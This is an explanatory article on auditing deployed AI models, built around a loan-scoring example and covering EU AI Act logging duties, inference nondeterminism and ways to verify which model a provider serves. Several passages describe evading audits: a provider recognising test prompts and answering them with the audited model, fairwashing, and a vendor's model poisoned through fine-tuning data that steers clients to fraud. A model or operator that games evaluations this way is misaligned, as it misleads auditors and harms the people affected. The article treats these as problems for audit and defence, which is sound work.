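# Auditability and Interpretability of AI Models in Use, from Data to Retirement

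## Models in use and the terms needed to judge them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has fitted to past examples. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, welfare agencies to select claims for investigation, hospitals to read scans, and many people to get answers to questions in plain language. The model receives a case that was not among its examples, and a person's loan, benefit or treatment may depend on the output. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union law of that name, notes that when nobody can find out why a system produced a decision, it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring or in an application for benefits.

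### One loan application, from data to decision

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 past loans and knows, for each, whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. From every application it takes three facts, which practitioners call features: the share of income that goes on debt payments ($d$), the number of missed payments in the last two years ($m$), and the years in the current job ($y$). Training is the search for the weights that make these features predict the known outcomes as well as possible. With logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

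$z = -3.0 + 4.0\,d + 0.8\,m - 0.1\,y$

$\text{probability of default} = 1/(1+e^{-z})$

A new applicant spends 40% of her income on debt payments, has one missed payment on file, and has been in her job for four years. For her, $z = -3.0 + 1.6 + 0.8 - 0.4 = -1.0$, so the probability of default is about 27%. Running a trained model on new input like this is called inference, and it does not change the model's weights.

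To decide whether to lend to an applicant with a 27% probability of default, a lender needs a threshold, which is set outside the model. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs it 4, lending is profitable on average only while $(1-p) \times 1$ exceeds $p \times 4$, which means while $p$ is below 20%. The applicant is above that threshold, so the lender turns her down. If the lender had put the cost of a default at 2 units, the threshold would have been 33%, and she would have received the loan with the same score. Anyone who examines only the model will therefore miss the threshold that led to her refusal.

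The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate the division between training and inference with a spam filter. Developers train the filter on emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and in use it sorts new emails by the patterns found in the old ones. The same division holds for much larger models. In a large language model, training adjusts billions of weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. At inference, the model predicts one token at a time, adding each to the input before predicting the next, until the answer is complete. The output is text, usually with no threshold applied to it, and the reader decides what to do with it.

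The same guidelines also sort outputs by how much is left for a person to do. The figure of 27% is a prediction. The word "refuse" on a loan officer's screen is a recommendation, and if the lender's software sends the refusal letter without anyone reviewing it, the output has become a decision. In practice, it can be hard to tell a recommendation from a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a tool for screening job candidates that labels some of them "high risk". Human review is formally part of the process, but recruiters may rank those candidates lower or exclude them before a caseworker opens the file. For choices about the terms of someone's employment, the draft also treats a system as making the decision when a person formally decides but relies significantly on its output.

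### Two meanings of "inference"

Engineers call running a model "inference". In statistics, law and ordinary speech, an inference is a conclusion, and with models of this kind it is often a conclusion about a person, such as that an applicant is a bad risk. Both meanings appear in official texts. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which the European Commission quotes, defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", while the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system refers to "inferring" a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images.

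It helps to judge the run and the conclusion separately because either can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. The run is flawless, and anyone who repeats it will get 27% again, but the conclusion is wrong. Without the missed payment, her probability of default is 14%, well under the threshold, so she should have had the loan. Or suppose the file is correct, but a software fault enters her time in the job in months, as 48, when the model expects years. Her probability of default then drops below half a percent, which is nonsense.

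These faults call for different checks. Someone can check the run by redoing the arithmetic with the same input, weights and threshold. Checking the conclusion requires evidence from outside the computer: from the credit bureau, the applicant herself, or the later history of borrowers with similar scores, which would show whether about 27 in every 100 defaulted. Even a well-calibrated score describes a group of people who share three features, so it can't establish whether this applicant will repay. The conclusion can also outlast the run by years if it is kept in a file that other people consult.

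### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places no requirements on the great majority of systems. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes into that class. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law already requires a third-party assessment. The second is a list of uses, Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring. Classification depends more on the use than on the technique. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is on the list, but under the draft guidelines, software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows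 the ranking to nobody else is not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone Annex III systems, sixteen months after the original date, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in the technical standards and the national authorities. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that has since been updated. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

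It is unclear whether the lender's formula is an "AI system". The legal test is whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs, and the European Commission's guidelines read that word broadly enough to include the building phase, when a computer derives a model from data. Rules written only by people fall outside the definition. So do systems that improve or speed up well-established optimisation methods, and the guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. Yet the Commission also gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The guidelines are not binding and rule out classifying systems automatically by type, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A lender using logistic regression therefore has an argument for staying outside the Act, though perhaps not a very safe one.

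### Stages and roles

A model's life runs from data collection to retirement, and different people handle it at different stages. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the EU AI Act's original definitions, defines two of these roles. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A lender that builds a model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

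The other roles matter just as much, but most of them are missing from the list of 68 definitions. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and override it when needed, here the loan officer. An auditor checks the system against a stated standard from outside the team that runs it. The nearest legal term is "conformity assessment body", an outside organisation that tests, certifies and inspects. The regulator is on the list as the "market surveillance authority". The affected person here is the applicant.

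| Stage | What happens to the loan model | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Staff gather old loans and settle what counts as a default | Provider |
| Training | Software fits the weights | Provider |
| Validation | Staff compare candidate versions and test the chosen one on loans it was not trained on | Provider, sometimes an outside assessor |
| Deployment | The lender sets the threshold and starts to score applicants | Deployer, overseer, affected person |
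| Monitoring | Defaults, complaints and overrides come in, and somebody reviews them | Deployer, overseer, provider, auditor, regulator |
| Change | New weights, new features or a new threshold | Provider or deployer, then the auditor again |
| Retirement | The lender switches the model off and keeps or deletes its records | Deployer, or the provider or regulator in a recall |

The applicant first becomes involved at the fourth row, and the loan officer usually does too. By then, other people have already made the choices that matter most in the applicant's case, such as whether to record a payment three weeks late as "missed".

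"Validation" in the table covers two uses of data that the Act treats separately. Providers use validation data to tune the training process, mainly to prevent overfitting, in which the model fits chance patterns in the old loans and then does badly on new ones. They use testing data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. A provider that tunes on its testing data no longer has an independent evaluation, and the reported accuracy will probably be too high.

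Past decisions are harder to check once a model has changed. Some systems keep adjusting their own weights in use, and the European Commission points out that the adapted system may then give different results for the same inputs. A lender that retrains its model once a quarter has the same problem, though the changes are less frequent. Nobody can explain what the model did with an application without knowing which version was running that day. The Act calls a larger change a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new threshold can lead to thousands of people being refused, whether or not it meets that definition.

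People can also challenge a model's decisions after it is retired. An applicant whom the lender refused in March may complain in November, when the model is no longer in use but the refusal still stands.

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation, auditability

People often use interpretability, auditability and explainability interchangeably. Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) criticised this in *The Need for Standardised Explainability* and matched each term to a question. Interpretability answers "How does the AI model behave?", auditability answers "Does the AI model behave as expected?", and explainability answers how the model takes every single decision. They treated the three as levels of understanding and argued that explainability, the most demanding, gives the firmest assurance that a model behaves as it should.

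The questions are useful, but the ranking is mistaken because auditability depends on things outside the model. The following definitions keep the ideas separate.

- **Transparency** is disclosure: how much the operator makes known about a system, from the bare fact that a model is in use to its complete code and weights.
- **Interpretability** is a property of the model itself. A person can read its actual decision logic and follow it.
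- An **explanation** is an account of why one particular output came out as it did. For the three-feature loan model, anyone can take it straight from the weights: without the missed payment the applicant would have scored 14% and passed. For a model that nobody can read, a separate method has to construct the account afterwards. Such a post-hoc explanation may or may not match what the model computed, and the degree of match is its faithfulness.
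- **Auditability** means that someone other than the operator can check, from evidence, what the model did and whether it met a stated standard.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to the next question and finally to a result. Benchekroun and colleagues class decision trees as highly interpretable, and small ones are. But if a lender published a tree with 10,000 branches, counting each route from top to bottom as a branch, the model would be fully transparent and still too large for anyone to understand by reading it. At one minute per branch, reading it would take about four working weeks, and the reader would forget the early branches long before the end. A single decision would still be easy to explain. If the tree were evenly balanced, an applicant would pass through only about 14 questions, and the lender could print them on her refusal letter.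 But she could not learn by reading the tree how it treats people like her in general, or whether another branch approves applicants with worse finances. Someone would have to write a program to find out. Publishing the tree also would not prove that the lender used it on the day it refused her.

A second lender uses a ten-line scorecard that is easy to follow. Applicants gain points for each year in a job, lose points for missed payments, and qualify for a loan if they reach 500. But the lender keeps no record of the inputs, the totals or the version of the scorecard in use. When an applicant disputes her refusal, the lender replies that she scored 480. That may be true, but nobody can now establish which figures the clerk entered, whether the pass mark was 500 that week, or whether the clerk refused her despite a passing score. Nor can anyone work out how often the scorecard turned down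 women or people from one district. The decision logic is interpretable but there is no auditability, a combination that the idea of ascending levels cannot accommodate.

The third lender runs a neural network, a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, with several million weights. A person cannot learn why an applicant was refused by reading the weights. However, the lender keeps a complete log of every input, the model version, the score, the threshold, and what the loan officer did and when. An auditor with access to the log and the stored model can rerun the disputed application to confirm the score, change one input to see how the score changes, compare refusal rates between groups, and see how often officers overrode the model. The auditor can check much more here than with the scorecard, but the check is still partial. The model may contain a rule that no test triggered,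 and the log holds repayment histories only for people who got loans, so the auditor cannot tell from it how many refused applicants would have repaid.

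## Auditability: records that let a past decision be reconstructed

The lender with the neural network could satisfy an auditor on most points because it had kept a complete log. To reconstruct a decision, the auditor has to know which version of the model ran, what input it received, which settings applied, what it produced, and what a person then did with the result. The auditor also needs a way to detect whether anyone has altered the record since. One gap can make this impossible, as it did for the lender with the ten-line scorecard.

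### A log entry for a credit score

For the applicant with the 27% probability of default, a usable entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 10482, 3 March 2026, 10:14 | Ties the entry to one refusal letter |
| Model version | Version 3.2, with a hash of the weights file | Identifies the weights to rerun |
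| Source documents | Credit bureau report, payslip, employer's letter | Allows a check of the facts |
| Features as the model received them | $d = 0.40$, $m = 1$, $y = 4$ | Exposes errors of unit or copying |
| Score | 0.269 | The rerun should give the same number |
| Threshold | 0.20, in force since 12 January | Explains the step from score to refusal |
| Recommendation | Refuse | |
| Human action | Officer opened the file at 10:31 and confirmed at 10:33, no comment | Separates the officer's decision from the model's output |
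| Previous entry | Hash of the entry for application 10481 | Exposes later changes |

The entry stores the applicant's facts both as documents and as numbers because errors occur when one is converted to the other. Only the row with the features would reveal an error like the one that changed four years in the job to 48.

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Since each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, a lender that rewrites the March entry has to recompute every later entry too. A computer could do that overnight, so someone outside the lender's control also needs to hold a copy of a hash from the chain. If the lender sends the day's last hash to its auditor every evening, the auditor can detect a later rewrite because the recomputed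 hash won't match the one it holds. The chain of hashes still can't show that an entry was true when the lender wrote it, or that every decision got an entry. To check for missing entries, the auditor has to compare the log with another record, such as the refusal letters.

### A log entry for a language model

Suppose the lender also uses a vendor's language model to read each applicant's documents and write a summary for the loan officer. The output now depends on much more than three numbers.

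| Field | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's dated version name. If the lender runs the model itself, the hash of the weights, the serving software, and the type and number of processors |
| System prompt | The lender's standing instructions to the model, in full |
| Prompt | The officer's request and the text of the applicant's documents |
| Retrieved documents | The passages of lending policy that search software added to the prompt, copied as they stood |
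| Tool calls | Each query the model sent to another system, such as the credit bureau's database, and the reply |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, any cut-off for unlikely tokens, maximum length, random seed |
| Output | The full text and the reason generation stopped |
| Afterwards | Any filter or edit applied to the text, and what the officer did |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. The software derives its random draws from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws.

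Much of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how fast it decays. The contents of the processors' memory disappear first, often within a single request, followed by the assembled prompt unless someone has arranged to save it. The store of retrievable documents lasts longer but keeps changing, so a link to the lending policy is less reliable than a saved copy. Weights and training data last longest.

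### Why a second run may give a different answer

Anyone who redoes the arithmetic of the three-feature loan model will get 0.269. An auditor who has every field in the table and reruns a language model with the temperature set to zero may still get text that differs from the original output.

The root of the problem is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. But rounding doesn't explain why the order varies between runs. The lab argued that it is mostly wrong to attribute this, as is common, to the many cores of a GPU (the type of processor that runs most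 large models) finishing in an unpredictable order. It pointed out that a GPU which repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

A request's output can vary with the size of the batch in which the server processes it alongside other users' requests, because the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on traffic, which no single user can see or control. The resulting numerical differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and every later token then depends on that choice. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then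 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

That difference is trivial, but others change the answer. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues found that changing only the load on the server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The number and type of GPUs also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is largest in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where an early rounding difference can affect more of the text that follows. A mismatch on rerun is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and an operator with something to hide can blame the mismatch on server load or hardware.

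Operators can remove the variation, but the software then runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, a job took 42 seconds with these routines and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving language models, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

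The slowdown from deterministic modes has fallen quickly. Xin and colleagues found that those of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times. Their method keeps the fast routines and fixes only the few values the software uses to choose among them. Reproducibility is guaranteed only while those values stay the same, so the log should also record them. An operator's claim that a server is "deterministic" needs testing. *Vosti* (2026) describes tests that varied more than the batch, including whether the server reused earlier work on a shared opening passage, and found mismatches in the deterministic modes of both SGLang and vLLM.

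An auditor may be able to check a recorded answer without an identical rerun. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) feeds the recorded prompt and answer to a trusted copy of the model in one pass and computes which token the model would have picked at each position, given the same seed. Each position starts from the recorded text, so one mismatched token does not affect the rest. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens of output, the method could also detect almost without error when a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save money that can lower quality. The check requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and it is less sensitive when the auditor's GPUs differ from the provider's. For a language model, "reproducible" is probably most useful when it means that the recorded answer fits the recorded model at nearly every token.

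### Checking that the served model is the audited one

A version name in a log is only the operator's claim about which model it used. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *SoK* that nobody can hold a developer accountable for a model without first proving whose model it is. An operator could also show auditors a fair model and serve its customers a biased one, a trick known as fairwashing.

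The easiest check is to compare hashes. An auditor records the hash of the weights file it tested, and the operator later shows that the file on its server has the same hash. A match proves that the files are identical, but not that the server answered from that file or that the software around it worked. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's inference service that a hash of the weights would not have caught. It went undetected for weeks and kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

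**Statistical tests on outputs** don't require the operator's cooperation. An outsider sends prompts and checks whether the answers look like those of the claimed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. This doesn't prove fraud, since an undisclosed system prompt or sampling setting can also shift the answers. Small changes are hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance. They also describe how a provider could evade such tests, by sending only some requests to a cheaper model or by recognising test prompts and answering those with the claimed model.

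TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with both honest variation and partial substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and scores how improbable each returned answer is under that model. Honest settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch together, so the method adjusts for a common shift and then counts the answers that remain far outside the normal range. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16. Across 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, as served by its developer. With ordinary user settings, it never detected that substitute at a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of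 the time at a quarter. An auditor checking whether a vendor is running the version that passed the audit needs to distinguish between such neighbouring releases. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models.

**Hardware attestation** shifts trust to the chip. The processor runs the software in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote party can check that signature against the chip maker's keys. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% on well-configured servers and 30–40% on standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only the slowdown, assuming that the protection works. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the protection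 on the earlier H100 chips had gaps, since neither the GPU's main memory nor the direct links between GPUs were encrypted, which the next generation fixed. Attestation also covers only what the measurement includes. If the measured program loads its weights from disk afterwards, it has to check their hash itself, or the signature will not show which model ran.

**A zero-knowledge proof** can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works rather like a hash, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. The checker need not trust the hardware or see the weights. The obstacle has been the computation required. *zkComposer* (2026) reports measurements in which an earlier system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model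 had generated in under a tenth of a second.

By November 2026 the gap was much smaller for exact proofs. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak the weights of a closed model, so Solberg intends it for open ones. Exact proofs also need exact arithmetic, so the provider has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's most likely token matched the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions. An auditor should therefore test the whole-number version, since that is what customers get. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks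 a single token.

Two other designs check only part of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the provider's normal software unchanged and proves a random sample of the computation. At the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would require 6.6 times as many samples. Song chose the default to catch coarse cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a few random paths through the network from output back to input and checks the arithmetic along them. Proving takes milliseconds, but the guarantee covers only substitute models that behave very differently from the real one.

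Even the strongest of these proofs covers only the run, and not whether the missed payment on the applicant's file was really hers.

### The AI Act's logging duties, and who holds the evidence

The AI Act will make part of this record compulsory for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. Article 12, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise it, requires these systems to support automatic logging of events over their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned. Article 19 covers the retention of those logs. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities, and Article 73 requires providers to report such incidents. The Act defines no mechanism for proving which model version produced a given output. How long logs are kept matters as much as what they contain, because if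 an applicant whom the lender refused in March complains in November, the entry needed is eight months old.

The organisation with the legal duty may not have the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision. In a November 2026 analysis, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot observes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing. The company could save some of this itself, but suppliers hold the rest.

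Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical case in which a financial advice firm uses a vendor's language model. Over several weeks, the model starts to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can use its prompts, logs, stored documents and tool calls to show that its policy checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but it can't look inside the model. The vendor can, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data. The regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over, then learns that the vendor has already updated the model. It can show that harm occurred but not where it came from. Nobody has yet tested the procedure on a collection of real investigations, but it seems hard to avoid the pattern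 the case describes, in which the vendor usually holds the durable evidence that best explains a failure and people elsewhere are usually the first to notice the harm.

A vendor's **silent update** can leave a gap in even a careful deployer's records. Suppose the lender's vendor replaces its hosted model in June and keeps the same name. The lender has logged everything it knows, but the refusals of May and July came from different models, and the tests it ran in spring no longer describe the model it is using. The lender can partly guard against this by sending the vendor the same 50 test applications every night. If the model produces scores, any change in them reveals that something has changed and narrows the date to a day. Changes are harder to detect in a language model because its outputs ordinarily vary, and a vendor that recognises the test cases could give them special treatment.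 Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, configuration and retrieved material used to produce it. This would establish which version ran in May, but nobody could rerun that version if the vendor had deleted it. A deployer therefore needs a contract that obliges the vendor to keep old versions and announce new ones.

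A chain of systems can go wrong even when every log is accurate. Suppose a document reader takes the applicant's income from her payslip, the loan model scores her, and a rules program sends the letter. Her debt payments are 960 a month, which is 30% of her gross pay of 3,200. But the reader picks up her net pay of 2,400, so the loan model receives 40%. With the correct figure, her probability of default would have been 19.8%, just under the threshold, and she would have had the loan. The reader's log correctly shows that it found 2,400 on the payslip, and the loan model's log correctly shows an input of 40% and a score of 27%, which a rerun confirms. The error occurred in the handover, because one system supplied net pay and the next was designed to use gross pay. To find it, an auditor needs a case number shared by all the systems, and a record from each of what it received, what it passed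 on and how the figure was defined.

Trusted hardware does not yet fill this gap. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware for AI agents, found that the evidence on NVIDIA's H100 mainly concerns keeping data confidential during inference. Much less of it concerns whether messages between systems are authentic or where their contents came from.

### The privacy objection

A log that can reconstruct everything also stores applicants' payslips, debts and private conversations. Thieves may copy it, and the operator may use it in ways the applicants never agreed to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that the most useful evidence may contain personal data or trade secrets, and that investigators' access has to be balanced against the need to protect both.

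For the credit score the objection is fairly weak. The entry adds a few numbers to a file the lender has to hold anyway, and without it the person whose privacy is at stake can't contest the refusal. The lender can also keep only hashes in the long-lived log and store the documents elsewhere, under tighter access and with an earlier deletion date. If the applicant later produces her own copy of the payslip, a matching hash proves that it is the one the lender used. The lender should mix a secret random number into each hash, because otherwise anyone could recover a short entry like "one missed payment" by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

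The privacy objection to keeping records is stronger for language models. People tell chat assistants about illnesses and divorces that no loan form would ask about, and the conversation itself is the evidence. Once the operator deletes the text, a stored hash is useless unless someone else kept a copy. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the model's weights and the vendor's instructions from a checker, but anyone who wants to know why the assistant gave bad advice still has to read what it was told. An operator can keep full text for a short time, and for longer only where the conversation contributed to a decision about someone. Complaints that arrive after the text is deleted will then fail for lack of evidence, but a longer retention period would expose everyone else's conversations for the sake of those few complaints.

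## What an audit can find, and the access it needs

In an audit, someone independent enough for others to trust the result compares evidence with a stated criterion. Suppose the lender's log shows that it approved 35% of applicants from one district and 30% of those from another. To judge whether the lender did anything wrong, an auditor has to compare those figures with a standard, such as a rule that approval rates in the two districts may differ by at most three percentage points.

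An audit's finding can depend on which fairness criterion the auditor chooses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that it met a different criterion, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Both sides used the same data. A finding that a system is fair is therefore of little use unless the auditor names the criterion.

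Testing is narrower than auditing. A test produces an observation, for example that the loan model correctly predicted the outcomes of 91% of 1,000 old loans. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that an auditor has to judge whether such evidence is adequate for a particular claim and state the limits of that judgement. If only twelve of the 1,000 borrowers were self-employed, the test may be sound and still provide almost no evidence about self-employed applicants.

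Monitoring means repeating a measurement while the system is in use, usually by the people who run it. Certification is a formal statement that a system meets a standard, and an audit can supply the evidence for it. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to be continuous, with running estimates of the risk that a deployed system breaks a set limit. That seems sensible for systems that change every week, but continuous auditing would just be monitoring without the limit and the independent judge.

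### Who audits, and what they examine

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, divide auditors by their relation to the audited organisation. An internal auditor is part of the organisation. An external auditor is an outsider hired under a contract that sets the scope. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit, has no such contract. The last two terms are confusing because Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, count anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party. "Commissioned" and "independent" are clearer names for outside auditors with and without a contract.

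Internal auditors can usually see the most, but they also have the strongest reasons to be lenient. Independent auditors have less reason to be lenient but usually get less access, and some see only what any customer sees because they never tell the company that they are auditing it. A commissioned auditor may get good access, but the client pays for the audit and helps choose the questions.

Audits also differ in what they examine. In a process audit, the auditor examines how the organisation works, including who approved the 20% threshold, how staff tested the latest version and what happens to complaints. In an outcome audit, the auditor examines results, such as error rates and refusals. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for outcomes and call the combination of the two "assurance". They tried their combined method on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation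 tool in a public agency. They claim to have shown only that process and outcomes each give an incomplete signal, not that good process causes good outcomes. For example, a lender with thorough committee minutes can still refuse the wrong people, and one with good figures this year may have nobody to notice when they get worse.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define four kinds of access:

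| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets, compare groups, search by hand for harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each token | Use those values to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and permission to train the model further | Search for failures systematically, study the internal mechanism, look for dormant abilities |
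| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Trace a fault to its source, check what the developer knew and did |

Activations are the intermediate values a network computes while producing its output. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly, so an auditor can use them to choose which direction to search for a failure. Outside-the-box access provides a separate kind of evidence, and an auditor may have it with or without the weights. Vadlamani and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, to mean controlled access for trusted outside auditors who assess documentation and evaluation protocols. Much of that is outside-the-box access in Casper and colleagues' terms.

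Documents and data can't replace access to the model itself. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or training procedure can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. But documents and data can still expose a bad decision early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking software gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the resulting problems until 2019. An auditor who had seen that weight could have asked someone to justify it.

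Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. It yields evidence about the specific model people will face, it exposes few secrets, and the same test works on models with different designs. They accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues went further and argued that an audit with black-box access alone cannot be rigorous. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

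1. No auditor can try every input. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, never that none does.
2. Auditors therefore have to choose inputs by judgement, and their findings depend on the choice. Ordinary test sets have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training).
3. A system can pass simple statistical tests of non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them.
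4. Outputs do not reveal which component produced them. An auditor can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter, and can offer little help with repairs.
5. Explanations constructed from inputs and outputs alone often misidentify the cause of a decision.
6. Auditors with the weights and the documentation can do better on all these points.

For the last premise, they cite attacks on language models. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. They also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Querying the model can only produce examples. If the auditor trains a classifier on the model's activations and it can't predict whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the answers don't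 depend on the user's politics.

They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and should get more access where the public wants more scrutiny. They add that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives people unfounded trust in a system.

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a practising auditor, disputes the paper's list of black-box limitations point by point. On this view, an audit is meant to determine whether something is going wrong, and finding the cause is a job for engineers. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a motive to find fixable ones. mathbabe also argues that a system's underlying reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, and that auditors don't have to rely on invented inputs, because they can use all the available historical data to see how the system treated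 actual people.

The reply answers the complaint about repairs, at least for outcome audits, but it is less convincing about inputs. Historical records cover only past situations, and they are not black-box evidence in Casper and colleagues' sense, because the company has to hand them over. The two sides also seem to have different criteria in mind. An auditor can measure an average, such as an approval rate, from outputs alone. But if the criterion is that a system must never do something, rare failures matter most, and a set of outputs with no failures is weak evidence that the system meets it. White-box access doesn't settle that either, since Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods for reading a model's internals imperfect.

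### Trade secrets, privacy and security

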